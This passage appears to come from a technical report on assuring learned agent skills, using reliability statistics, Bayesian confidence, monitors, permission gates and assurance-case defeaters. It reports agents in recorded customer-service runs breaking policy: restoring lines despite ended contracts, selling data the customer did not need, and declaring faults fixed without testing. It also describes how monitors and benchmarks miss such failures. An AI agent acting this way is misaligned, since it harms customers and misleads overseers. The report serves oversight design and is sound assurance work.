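Testing enough to demonstrate a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is inconvenient but feasible. It is infeasible for the most critical aircraft systems, which regulators expect to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure. The limit is therefore less excessive than it seems when considering a single aircraft.

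Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer with no prior opinion about how often a program fails. After seeing it run for t₀ hours without failing, this observer should give it a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so the observer must see a billion hours without failure, about 114,000 years, before giving the program an even chance of a billion more. Roughly the same is true of requests, so 3,000 clean refunds give an even chance that the next 3,000 will be clean.

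An observer can test for less time only by starting with more confidence. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a program must have a 50 percent chance of surviving a million hours, and the test lasts 1,000 hours. The observer has to start out believing the chance is 46 percent. A test without failures raises that to 50 percent, so nearly all the confidence was there before the test.

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour mission. Testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once until the first failure would still take 114 years.

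Littlewood and Strigini also examined two ways around the problem. One is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. This has diminishing returns, because frequent faults show up first and rare ones take increasingly long to find. In their data from a command and control system, the estimated time between failures rose less than fourfold from the 40th failure to the 130th, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

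Another approach is to have several teams write the same program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two of them will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence predicts. Three refund skills written by the same language model would probably be even more alike.

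Learned skills can be tested faster than aircraft systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives only one input a day in real use, and each test takes a tenth of a second, a million years of use can be tested in 16 months. A refund skill is closer to that case than a flight controller is, because a shop can run thousands of copies in parallel without waiting for customers. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure, which would cost $30,000 at a cent per trial.

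However, Butler and Finelli warn that someone or something must also check every answer. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agree that cheap simulation has made long tests feasible, but find that doubts about the checker and the test equipment now matter more. If there is a 1 percent chance that the refund checker can't detect some kind of mistake, 3 million clean results can't remove that doubt. Littlewood and Strigini also deny that they set a fixed limit on what testing can show, although people often assume they did. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

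According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, while acknowledging that it is very hard to demonstrate extremely high reliability that way.

A more practical response is to require less of the software. When Britain licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s, its software protection system was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence was strong enough. As Bishop and colleagues recount, a review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 was acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system could provide more of the protection. Later tests supported the weaker figure with high confidence. For a refund skill, the account limit serves the same purpose as the simpler hardware.

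### Adding what the reviewer already believes

Most reviewers know something about a skill before they test it. They may have read the code or seen the same agent write similar skills. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with test results, but it normally requires reviewers to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone could justify all of those probabilities.

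Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the reviewer, who makes only one or two statements. The method assumes the worst about everything else. Bishop and colleagues introduced it using the example of an expert who is 99 percent sure that a system fails at most once in 2,000 demands and will say nothing more.

If we are 99 percent sure, before any tests, that a system fails on at most 1 in 2,000 demands, the worst case consistent with that belief is a 99 percent chance that the rate is exactly 1 in 2,000 and a 1 percent chance that the system always fails. The probability that the next demand fails is then 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1, or about 1.05 percent. That belief alone therefore only justifies planning for a failure probability about 21 times as high as 1 in 2,000.

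Suppose the system now passes 50 tests. It evidently doesn't always fail, so the worst case is now a lower failure rate. A system that fails nearly every time would almost certainly have failed a test, while one that hardly ever fails would do little harm. The worst case is in between, at a failure rate of about 2 percent, since such a system still has a 36 percent chance of passing all 50 tests. Allowing for that possibility, the probability that the next demand fails is 0.0573 percent, or about 1 in 1,745.

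The calculation is very sensitive to the expert's confidence. This table gives the worst-case number of failures per 1,000 demands for three levels of prior confidence in the same 1-in-2,000 claim:

| Clean trials | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 1.3 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

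A shop that wants at most one failure per 1,000 requests could therefore stop after 10 clean trials if it began 99 percent sure, but would need up to 100 if it began 90 percent sure. These totals are far below the earlier 2,995 partly because they are based on the average chance that the next request fails, whereas 2,995 clean trials rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher at 95 percent confidence. But most of the reduction comes from the prior belief, which somebody has to defend without using the same trials.

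This is difficult for learned skills. Littlewood and Strigini give a rule for track records. If nobody knows how good a development method is, and it has succeeded n times out of n, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). An agent would need 98 earlier skills that all met the 1-in-2,000 claim to justify 99 percent confidence that the next one will meet it too. The new skill also has to be similar to the old ones, and the shop has to know that the old ones met their claims. If the shop starts only 50 percent sure, the same method gives about six failures per 1,000 after 50 clean trials.

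The worst-case figure also never falls below the rate in the expert's original statement, because the expert gave no reason to believe in anything better, unless the expert gives the system some chance of being perfect. The figure then keeps falling as clean trials accumulate. Allowing for perfection may be reasonable for a ten-line function with a formal proof, but it is harder to defend for a skill that relies on a language model to read customers' emails.

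Zhao and colleagues apply the method to neural networks. They base their initial confidence in a network on how a team built and checked it, then add to that confidence with results from operation. They assume that the network and its surroundings stay fixed, but an agent that keeps rewriting its skills would violate that assumption.

### Replacing an incumbent

A shop often has years of records for the incumbent and a good reason to think the candidate is better. Regulators already accept arguments of this kind. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) mention American rules for medical devices "substantially equivalent" to one on the market, and a French requirement that changes to railways keep them at least as safe as before. They then ask how much, numerically, such a belief should add to confidence in the new system.

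Suppose the shop is 99 percent sure that the incumbent fails at most once in 1,000 requests, and 90 percent sure that the candidate is no worse. In the worst case, the candidate has an 11 percent chance of failing on its first request. The chance is this high mainly because the shop has a 10 percent doubt about the candidate, and a worse candidate might fail every time. After 10 trials without a failure, the worst case drops to about 5 failures per 1,000 requests, and after 1,000 such trials it drops to 1.04 failures.

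More trials bring the figure closer to one in 1,000 but never below it, because they show only that the candidate is no worse than the incumbent, whose own rate could be as high as one in 1,000. To claim a lower figure for the candidate, the shop must know more about the incumbent, for example from a longer record.

Littlewood and colleagues prove that using beliefs about the incumbent's failure rate as the prior for the candidate, then updating it with the candidate's test results, is optimistic even when the candidate is certain to be no worse. A team with detailed records might do this in an effort to be cautious. But the improvement may have turned a terrible skill, which tests would quickly expose, into a moderately bad one that may pass them. A clean run is therefore weaker evidence than this prior implies.

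Comparing a candidate with the incumbent can even increase the amount of testing needed. In one example, an assessor who is 90 percent sure of the improvement needs 100,000 trials without a failure to claim a failure rate of about 1 in 9,000, while the ordinary count at 99 percent confidence gives about 40,000. In another example, an assessor who is certain of the improvement saves nearly half the trials. The incumbent's record therefore helps mainly assessors who have strong evidence that the candidate is no worse.

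For repaired software, Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50 percent confidence as a cautious starting point, since programmers fix more than they break. That may be too high for agents, whose accepted edits can break many tasks they had already solved. By the same formula, a shop that is 50 percent sure has a worst case of 1.3 failures per 1,000 after 1,000 clean trials. This is close to the figure for 90 percent, so the exact starting confidence matters little with enough testing.

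### Severity and exposure

The shop still has to choose the highest failure rate it will accept, which it can calculate from the loss it will tolerate. Let N be the number of requests before the next review, L the largest loss from one failure, and B the total loss the shop will tolerate on average. The failure rate must then be at most B/(N × L). Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about 3NL/B trials without a failure, which is three divided by the maximum rate, so doubling N or L doubles the testing needed.

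| Use, with a tolerable loss of $1,000 | Requests | Loss per failure | Highest rate | Clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds up to $100, one year | 10,000 | $100 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Refunds up to $20, one year | 10,000 | $20 | 1 in 200 | 598 |
| Refunds up to $100, first 500 requests | 500 | $100 | 1 in 50 | 149 |
| Supplier payments up to $10,000, one year | 10,000 | $10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |

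The $20 limit and the early review each save the shop thousands of trials, which is one argument for releasing a skill in steps. For supplier payments, requiring a person's approval would probably be cheaper than running and checking 300,000 realistic trials.

A developer who distributes the same skill to 1,000 shops has to count the requests across all of them. Each shop may find one wrong payment in 1,000 acceptable, but a fault in a shared skill can affect every shop on the same day.

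Averages are a poor guide when even one failure would be a disaster, such as deleting the only copy of a company's accounts. Suppose the company will accept at most a 10 percent chance of any such failure over the whole time it uses the skill. To support that at 95 percent confidence, it would need about 28 trials without such a failure for each expected use. A skill that runs once a month for a year would need about 340 trials, which is feasible using copies of the accounts. If the skill runs every minute, a single year of use would require nearly 15 million trials, and the company should instead remove the skill's permission to delete the accounts.

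## Evidence when the behaviour is not fully specified

All of these trial counts assume that somebody can tell a right result from a wrong one. With a learned skill, that may be the hardest part, for the following reason:

1. Certification shows that software meets its requirements and does nothing else that could cause harm.
2. A learned skill has no complete set of requirements.
3. A skill can therefore pass every check against its requirements and still fail to do what people want from it.

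The refund skill, for example, works from a short returns policy and whatever the agent inferred from a one-line request, which leave gaps. Some gaps are oversights, such as a missing rule against paying the same customer twice, and everyone would agree on the requirement once they saw it. Others are cases that nobody has decided. If a customer buys three shirts for the price of two and returns one, the policy may not indicate how much the shop owes. A partial specification is a statement of required behaviour that leaves relevant cases undecided.

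### Passing every check and missing the goal

Cho and Gupta put the conclusion in symbols. For a run τ of a skill, C(τ) = 1 if the run satisfies every clause that a monitor checks, and G(τ) = 1 if it achieves the user's goal. In general,

C(τ) = 1 ⇏ G(τ) = 1

where ⇏ means "does not imply". In their example of the backup that cannot be restored, the test confirms that the backup file exists and that its checksum, a number computed from the contents, is correct. A database upgrade then changes the format in which the database stores its records. The next backup still passes both checks. Restoring one backup on a spare machine would have exposed the problem, whereas a thousand more checksums would not.

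*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) shows how large this gap can be. Huang examined 456 recorded runs in which an agent handled customer service for a mobile phone company, with a second model playing the customers. The benchmark that supplied the runs scores them by outcome, and 225 passed. Huang checked every run against 19 rules from the company's policy and troubleshooting guide, and found that 160 of the 225 passing runs had broken at least one.

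In one of them, the agent read that a phone line's contract had ended, switched the line back on anyway, and then passed the customer to a human colleague. The policy forbids switching a line back on once its record shows an ended contract, but the benchmark required only the handover, so the run got full marks. Such a record came up in 32 runs. The agent broke the rule in 30 of them, and 22 of those 30 passed the benchmark.

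The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and current models may well break fewer rules. Many of the rules are procedural, so breaking one doesn't necessarily hurt the customer. But the benchmark could not have detected the violations, however serious they were.

More checks help only if somebody has understood the requirements correctly. Huang compared the rule checker with a separately written program for the same rules, and the two agreed on all 9,120 verdicts. That makes a coding error unlikely, but if the rules misstate the policy, both programs will make the same errors.

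Software testers call a reliable way of telling right results from wrong ones an oracle. When they don't have one, they can sometimes compare results with each other instead, which is called metamorphic testing. The shop may not know the right refund for one shirt out of three, but rewording the request shouldn't change the amount, and a customer who returns two shirts shouldn't get less than a customer who returns one. A skill that breaks either rule has made a mistake. But a skill that always refunds the list price instead of the price the customer paid would pass every comparison, because its errors are consistent.

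Cho and Gupta want the record to show when there is no oracle, and they don't accept a model's confidence in its own work as a substitute for one.

### Other arguments where tracing fails

The Ministry of Defence accepts, in both JSP 936 and the machine learning notes in Defence Standard 00-056, that a developer may be unable to trace a requirement through to the software, but the developer must still preserve the requirement's intent. Defence Standard 00-056 also requires the developer to record the chosen approach in the safety plan and supply an alternative argument that the system meets the requirement. That argument must be good enough to keep the hazard log valid. The hazard log is the project's record of how accidents could happen and how well each hazard is controlled.

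A developer who can't point to the sentence in the refund skill that prevents double payments could still use other evidence to argue that they won't happen. For instance, the payment system might reject a second refund for the same order, and tests on a slow connection might have produced no duplicate refunds.

This flexibility covers the step from the requirements to the software, but not the requirements themselves. Clause 9.4.2 still requires evidence that the set of safety requirements is complete and consistent, and that each one is correct and unambiguous. The notes therefore help a developer who knows what the skill must do but can't show which part of the skill does it, but they are little help to a team whose agent guessed the task from one sentence.

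A complete set of safety requirements is more achievable than a complete description of behaviour, because the contractor only has to cover the hazards. A shop could plausibly list the ways a refund could do serious harm, even though it could never list every correct refund.

That list should include harm from a skill that works properly, because the Ministry also requires contractors to consider the undesired effects of normal functions. For example, a skill that promptly refunds anything returned within 30 days may let thieves turn stolen goods into cash, and testing the skill's accuracy would not reveal this.

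### Requirements for data instead of behaviour

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has the same difficulty with neural networks, because nobody writes down what each part of a network should do. Under its approach, called learning assurance, developers write requirements for the data, the system's operating conditions, and how well its performance must carry over to new cases.

Engineers draw an ordinary project as a V, which runs down from the requirements to the code and back up through the tests. EASA and the company Daedalean introduced a W-shaped version in 2020. Its first V covers designing, training and checking the model, and its second covers building the model into the real system.

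*Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, by De Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, applies the method to an imaginary system that finds fighter aircraft in camera images so that a tanker can refuel them in flight. One requirement is that the system works under clear and cloudy skies. The developers turn this into four lighting conditions: sunny and cloudy mornings, and sunny and cloudy afternoons. They then require each condition to supply a quarter of the images used for training and for most of the testing.

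Other requirements set the mix of aircraft types and forbid using the same image in two datasets. The model must also work when the refuelling boom hides the aircraft. Separate test sets measure how the model performs on new images, how robust it is, and how well it estimates its own uncertainty.

A shop could likewise require a minimum number of each kind of request in the practice and test sets. The tests would then include rare kinds, but the mix would no longer match real use, so the overall score would be a poor estimate of the failure rate.

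Learning assurance also requires a correct answer for each example. People looking at a photograph can usually agree where the aircraft is, but they may not agree how much to refund for a scratched table. Better data reduces the number of detailed requirements someone has to write, but it doesn't provide a way to decide which answer is correct.

The aviation rules for this approach are unfinished. EASA already applies its first two concept papers on AI to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular design. It published its first proposal for general rules in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had not responded to them by September 2026. A second proposal will adapt the rules to individual areas of aviation.

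The matching industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America, is late too. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, but EUROCAE (2026), the European standards body, still listed the standard as under development that month.

The first version will cover only offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before it enters service. EUROCAE aims to publish a study in June 2027 of what reinforcement learning would require. EASA (2026) has released a draft concept paper that covers reinforcement learning and systems that work with no human present. It took comments on the draft until August.

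In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still describes uncertainty about how to certify airborne AI systems with confidence. The Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI separates systems that stop learning before they enter service from systems that keep learning in use. A self-improving agent is the second kind, which is harder to certify, but promotion can bring it closer to the first because the shop approves one fixed version of a skill, running on one fixed version of the model.

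### Intent, correctness and innocuity

A working group backed by the Federal Aviation Administration tried a more general approach in the 2010s. Instead of a fixed list of objectives like the one in DO-178C, an applicant would argue that a product has three "Overarching Properties". Holloway, who reconstructed the argument behind DO-178C, has written a guide to them. In slightly simplified form, they are:

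- **Intent:** the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour that people want.
- **Correctness:** the product does what the definition requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the definition doesn't require has no unacceptable effect.

The backup in Cho and Gupta's example has correctness but not intent. It meets its definition, a file with a valid checksum, but the definition doesn't require that the data can be restored, which is what people want from a backup.

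Innocuity concerns behaviour that nobody asked for. Suppose a script that looks up orders also saves customers' addresses in a temporary file. The script passes every test of the lookup because it returns the right orders. A reviewer who asks what each part of the script is for would find the file, and the developer would have to remove it or show that nobody else can read it.

This kind of review is feasible for a skill stored as code, but much harder for one that consists of instructions to a language model. The model can do many things the skill doesn't need, such as translating Latin or drafting threatening letters, and nobody could review them all individually. It is more practical to argue about the effects the model can have. If it can affect the outside world only by making a payment of up to $100 or sending the customer a message, any unrequested behaviour could cause harm only through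 a payment or a message.

Intent is the weak point for learned skills because it requires a complete definition of the intended behaviour, which they lack. A default rule can supply one: the shop could define the intended behaviour as following the policy where it gives an answer and handing every other request to a clerk. This definition covers every request, including the three shirts.

It is then difficult to show that the skill recognises when the policy gives no answer. The shop can collect requests that its staff agree are undecided and count how often the skill hands them over. This test will miss kinds of undecided case that nobody has thought of. If the default leads the skill to hand over half of all requests, the skill will also save much less work.

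The Overarching Properties have no list of acceptable evidence. An applicant has to persuade the regulator that the product has each property. In practice, this means writing something very like an assurance case.

### Limits instead of behaviour

Stating what a skill must never do is usually easier than describing everything it should do. The simplest limits are permissions. Cho and Gupta argue that a skill can't use anything outside its permissions if those permissions are tied to one exact version of the skill and every tool call goes through the mechanism that enforces them.

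Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, sets out how to prove that a skill stays within its limits. Metere's scheme has four verification levels: unverified, declared, tested and formal. Skills start as unverified, and a person has to approve every irreversible action. The agent may ask less often once a skill reaches the declared level or higher. The formal level requires a machine-checkable proof that the skill uses only the capabilities on its declared list, such as reading files or connecting to a particular website. The proof has three parts:

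- A program reads the skill's scripts without running them, works out every effect they could have, and compares those effects with the list. If a script contains something the program can't analyse, it assumes that any effect is possible.
- A single gateway receives all the model's tool calls and refuses any that need an unlisted capability, even if somebody has tricked the model into making them.
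- A search through possible sequences of calls looks for any in which something changes without a matching approved entry in the log.

Metere's example is a skill that summarises web pages. Its list of permitted actions included fetching pages from one site and reading from a cache, but the analysis found that its script also wrote to the cache. The write was probably harmless, but innocuity concerns this kind of unrequested behaviour, and a test of the summaries would have missed it.

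The published software is less thorough than the theory. By default, it searches the scripts for known patterns instead of fully analysing them, so it might miss a script that connects to the internet in an unusual way. It also goes through the sequences of calls one by one. Metere considers this practical for up to ten capabilities and eight calls, which already gives 214 million sequences, but expects an agent to make around 100 calls between checks of its log. Users can plug in more powerful tools for both jobs.

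A more serious problem is that once the proof succeeds and a skill reaches the formal level, the agent stops asking for approval of irreversible actions on the list. This seems reasonable for a skill that summarises web pages. But a refund skill must have "issue refunds" on its list, so the proof would remove the human check from every payment without establishing that any payment is right.

Limits can also depend on current conditions. Run-time assurance places simpler parts, which engineers can verify, around a function that is too complex to verify. The ASTM International standard F3269 describes this arrangement for aircraft. A monitor checks the complex function, and if the aircraft is about to cross a safety boundary, a switch transfers control to a simple, trusted fallback.

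The F-16 fighter's ground collision system works this way, except that the pilot takes the place of the complex function. The system continually calculates whether the aircraft can still pull up in time. At the last moment, it rolls the wings level and climbs, then returns control to the pilot.

Engineers can then concentrate their evidence on the monitor, the switch and the fallback, whose requirements are short enough to write out in full. One requirement is that the monitor must act while the fallback can still help. Suppose the shop's monitor stops the skill when refunds exceed $2,000 in an hour, but gets its total from a log that is a minute behind. A skill stuck in a loop that pays $100 four hundred times a minute could lose another $40,000 before the monitor reacts. If the payment system instead checks the total before releasing each payment, the loss can't exceed $2,000 an hour.

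The fallback can also do harm. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that no single response is safe for every robot, since one that is balancing or carrying a load may hurt someone by stopping immediately. Stopping a refund skill between two requests only leaves more work for the clerks, but stopping it after a payment and before the log entry could lead a clerk to pay the same customer again.

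### Permitted actions that are wrong

Even a well-designed limit leaves the skill free to make bad decisions inside it. In another of Huang's telecom runs, the agent found that a customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes and said that the data allowance was not the problem. After several failed repairs, it checked again, told the customer there was still plenty of data left, and then sold them an extra gigabyte for $2.

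The sale broke none of the rules. It was below the maximum of 2 gigabytes, and the agent had first checked the price and the customer's usage, as the policy requires. Huang found no violation of the rule about checking usage in any of the 181 runs where it applied, but the rule only required the agent to check the customer's usage, not to act on it.

A gate that blocks forbidden tool calls would stop some of the failures in the telecom runs but not others:

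| Telecom failure | Similar failure with refunds | Can a gate on tool calls stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring a line after its record shows an ended contract (30 runs) | Paying after the record shows an earlier refund | Yes; in a replay, the gate rejected all 30 calls |
| Skipping the diagnostic after fixing a device (23 runs) | Not telling the warehouse to expect a returned item | No; refusing calls can't make a missing call happen |
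| Selling extra data without having read that the allowance had run out (5 runs) | Refunding an item that the customer decided to keep | Only if someone has written a rule against it |
| Declaring a fault fixed without a successful test after the last change (112 runs) | Announcing a payment that has not gone through | No; this is a message, not a tool call |
| Restoring a line whose contract has ended but whose record is out of date | Paying a refund that another branch has already paid | No; the gate checks the record, which is wrong |

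Huang found the unsupported sales and announcements by comparing what the agent did with what it had read by then. This catches decisions that contradict the agent's information, but not decisions based on information that somebody has selected to mislead it. If a customer forwards only the helpful half of an email exchange with the shop, the refund may be wrong even though every fact the skill relies on is true. A program can check for that only after somebody has written down what counts as a fair selection.

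Training a monitor to recognise bad runs doesn't avoid the problem, because the monitor learns from somebody's labels. Huang trained one on the benchmark's verdicts. It flagged 161 of the 231 runs that the benchmark had marked as failures, but none of the 30 forbidden restorations.

Together, the methods flagged 407 of the 456 runs. Huang does not treat the other 49 as acceptable, since each method can detect only its own kind of failure. Only a new kind of check or an independent audit could settle whether those runs were acceptable.

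Huang also shows how an audit fits into a claim about failure rates. Let V be the event that a run violates a requirement that matters, F the event that it fails the automatic check, and B the event that it violates the requirement but passes the check. Then

Pr(V) ≤ Pr(F) + Pr(B)

More automatic testing reduces uncertainty only about Pr(F). If V means breaking any of the 19 rules, B happened in 160 of the 456 telecom runs (35 percent).

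To estimate Pr(B) for refunds, the shop needs a person to judge them by their purpose instead of by the checklist. Suppose the skill passes all 2,995 automatic tests, and a clerk then examines a random 299 of the results and finds nothing wrong. If the clerk misses nothing, the shop can be 95 percent confident that the checker would fail at most 1 run in 1,000, and 95 percent confident that at most 1 in 100 is wrong in a way the checker can't detect. Adding these limits, the shop can be at least 90 percent confident that no more than 1.1 percent of refunds are wrong. The confidence is lower for the combined limit because either of the two limits could be mistaken.

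Another million automatic tests would still leave that total above 1 percent. If the clerk examined the other 2,696 results and found nothing wrong, the total would drop to 0.2 percent. This would take about 90 hours at two minutes per result, so the shop might prefer to lower the refund limit and accept a higher failure rate.

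## Looking for objections and judging confidence

A reviewer needs a reason to stop asking for evidence, because there is always more to collect. A clerk who has checked 299 refunds can check more, and a second clerk can check the first one's work. The York group's ACARP rule is to stop when closing the next gap would cost far more than it is worth. But a team can apply that rule only to gaps it knows about, and it also has to know whether more of the same evidence would close them.

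### Weak evidence and missing evidence

In *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2020) distinguishes weak evidence from evidence that has something wrong or missing. Evidence is weak when there is too little of it, as with a short test or a hurried review. Rushby calls this "graduated" defeat because a team can strengthen the evidence by degrees. In "noetic" defeat, a flaw undermines the whole basis of the evidence. For example, the checker may be faulty, or the team may have tested a different version from the one it will install.

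Suppose the refund skill passes 299 tests and a reviewer still has five doubts:

| Doubt | Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 299 tests rule out only failure rates above 1 in 100 | Weak evidence | More tests, or a weaker claim |
| The tests include only six partly returned orders | Weak evidence | More orders of that kind |
| The checker can't detect double payments | Missing evidence | A checker that compares account balances |
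| The agent rewrote the skill after the tests | Missing evidence | Tests of the new version |
| Nobody considered refunds for stolen goods | Missing evidence | A new hazard study, and perhaps a new claim |

A reviewer can accept weak evidence when little is at stake, but not missing evidence, because more tests can't make up for what a checker fails to detect. Rushby therefore asks teams to manage weaknesses in the evidence but eliminate any flaw that undermines it.

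The acceptance gates of 2026 deal mostly with weakness, as SAGE's statistical test does.

### Raising and answering objections

A defeater, or specific reason for doubt, can target a claim, an argument step or an item of evidence. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, use three types from research on defeasible reasoning, which studies conclusions that new information can overturn. For the refund skill, they might be:

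- **Rebutting**, which contradicts the claim: "The skill paid one customer twice last Tuesday."
- **Undermining**, which attacks the evidence: "The test log comes from version 6, and the shop is installing version 7."
- **Undercutting**, which accepts the evidence but doubts that the claim follows from it: "The skill passed every test, but all the test customers wrote clear and complete requests."

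Undercutting objections are the easiest to overlook because nothing in the case is false. For each step, a reviewer has to ask how the conclusion could be false even if everything below it were true.

In Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0, a reviewer attaches an objection, called a defeater, to the part of the argument it challenges. The affected claim and every claim that depends on it then count as unsupported until somebody investigates. They don't count as false, because a gap in the argument for a skill doesn't show that the skill is bad.

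If the investigation confirms the objection, the team has to change the argument or the skill. If the objection is mistaken, the team records why and keeps the objection in the case, so the next reviewer with the same worry can find the answer. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) allow several levels of objection, so a reviewer can also challenge that answer.

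Suppose a reviewer objects that a refund skill might pay a customer twice when the payment system is slow. The developer answers that the payment system rejects a second refund with the same order number. The reviewer then points out that the shop issues a new order number when it sends a replacement item. If that is true, the original objection still holds for replaced items, and the developer must fix the skill or exclude those orders from the claim.

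A team can also decide to live with an objection, which is then called a residual doubt. The team must then show that the risk is small even if it has misjudged the doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby call a risk significant if it exceeds the threshold for concern on its own, and the team can't leave such a risk in place. Minor risks are each below the threshold, but many together might exceed it. They are manageable if their number and total severity stay below it. Negligible risks don't matter even in large numbers.

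A possible double payment of $100 would probably be significant for the shop. Rounding a refund up by a cent is a minor risk, manageable at 10,000 refunds a year because the total can't exceed $100. Occasional spelling mistakes in an internal log are negligible.

### When no new information would change the verdict

Under Assurance 2.0, a team can stop looking for objections only when the case is indefeasible, which means that no credible new information would change the decision. Some doubts may remain, but the team must have identified them and be confident that they don't matter.

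Rushby takes the criterion from the philosophy of knowledge and explains it with an example from Bertrand Russell. Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock, and it is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true only by luck. She has a reason for it, but she would no longer have that reason if she learned that the clock had stopped.

A shop whose checker approves everything can be lucky in the same way. It may promote a good skill, and nobody will notice the problem until the checker approves a bad one.

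A determined reviewer can think of doubts forever. Rushby argues that a good case makes nuisance objections easy to dismiss, since the author has usually considered something similar and recorded the answer. Goodenough and colleagues stop when a further doubt would no longer be credible. Both approaches depend on someone's judgement of what is credible, so two reviewers may stop at different points.

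The objection that nobody can rule out a hazard nobody has imagined is harder to answer. Rushby would have the author explicitly claim that the hazard list is complete, then support that claim with evidence about the method, the care taken and how well the method has worked before. This gives reviewers something specific to examine, though it won't reveal a missing hazard. Methods for studying the hazards of learned skills have almost no track record, so the claim of completeness will be one of the weakest parts of the case.

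### Arguing by elimination

Reviewers usually look for defeaters, or reasons to doubt a claim, in a finished argument. Goodenough and colleagues instead build the argument from defeaters. In this approach, now called eliminative argumentation, confidence in a claim grows only as people identify and remove reasons to doubt it, so a successful test adds confidence only when someone can name the doubt it removes.

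Their example is the keypad on a medical device. The claim is that its markings are unambiguous, and the evidence is a design review that found no ambiguities and logs that show no user errors. They list six doubts:

1. The reviewers looked at an old design.
2. The review process was deficient.
3. The logs are inaccurate.
4. There were too few user trials.
5. The users were not typical.
6. The conditions of use were not typical.

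In the example, the team has removed the first four doubts but not the last two. Goodenough and colleagues write the confidence in the claim as 4|6, read as "four out of six". This is a count of the doubts removed, not a probability of 67 percent. A confidence of 0|6 would mean only that the team had not yet removed any doubts, not that the claim was false.

The count of removed doubts would be a bad basis for accepting a skill. An agent at 4|6 could add 40 trivial doubts, remove them all and report 44|46, though the same two problems would remain. A more thorough reviewer who thought of four new doubts would turn 4|6 into 4|10, although the keypad had not changed. Goodenough and colleagues accept that the total matters little and focus on the doubts that remain.

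Bloomfield and Rushby cite the method's successful use for the protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. In their own notation, an author can attach the counterclaim "the skill is unsafe" to the claim "the skill is safe" and try to refute the counterclaim. This may help authors who tend to look only for evidence that a skill is safe.

GSN keeps doubts about evidence separate from the main argument. An author can mark a link in the diagram with an assurance claim point, a small labelled square that refers to a separate argument for trusting the link. For the refund skill, the main argument might link the claim about correct payments to the test report. The separate confidence argument would cover the checker, the tested version and the choice of requests. This keeps the main diagram short, but a manager who reads only that diagram will miss the conditions most likely to fail. Assurance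 2.0 puts such conditions into sideclaims, which are harder to skip.

GSN's notation for challenges suggests a simple promotion rule: no skill enters service while an unanswered challenge affects its top claim.

### Whether a learned skill can meet the criterion

Rushby bases assurance on considering every possible contingency, which requires people to know and list them. This is difficult for machine-learned software because its internal structure is opaque, and harder still when its surroundings are unpredictable.

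Within an afternoon, a reviewer might run out of credible objections to a ten-line script that reformats dates. But a refund skill that reads customers' emails could pay the wrong person because of some wording that nobody has tried, and that objection stays credible however much the skill is tested. A claim that the skill always pays correctly therefore can't meet the criterion.

A claim about the failure rate is more likely to survive objections because it allows for some failures. If the claim allows one failure in 1,000 requests, finding one wording that causes a failure doesn't refute it, provided customers rarely use that wording. But a wording that tricks the skill might be absent from last month's requests and become common the day after somebody posts it online. The case therefore has to address deliberate misuse separately, or limit the claim to a period in which the shop can detect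 such a change.

The claim that no single payment exceeds $100 is much easier to defend. A reviewer can list the ways around the account limit, such as an authorized employee raising it, and check each one.

A learned skill can therefore meet the criterion most easily for claims about the limits on its actions. It can meet it for claims about failure rates only while conditions remain like those in the tests. Rushby similarly suggests collecting and judging some of the evidence while such systems are running.

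### Putting a number on confidence

Even a case that survives every objection leaves some uncertainty. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, express this uncertainty as a reviewer's probability that a claim is true. This probability is separate from any failure rate in the claim. For example, a reviewer might be 95 percent confident that the skill makes at most one wrong payment per 1,000 requests.

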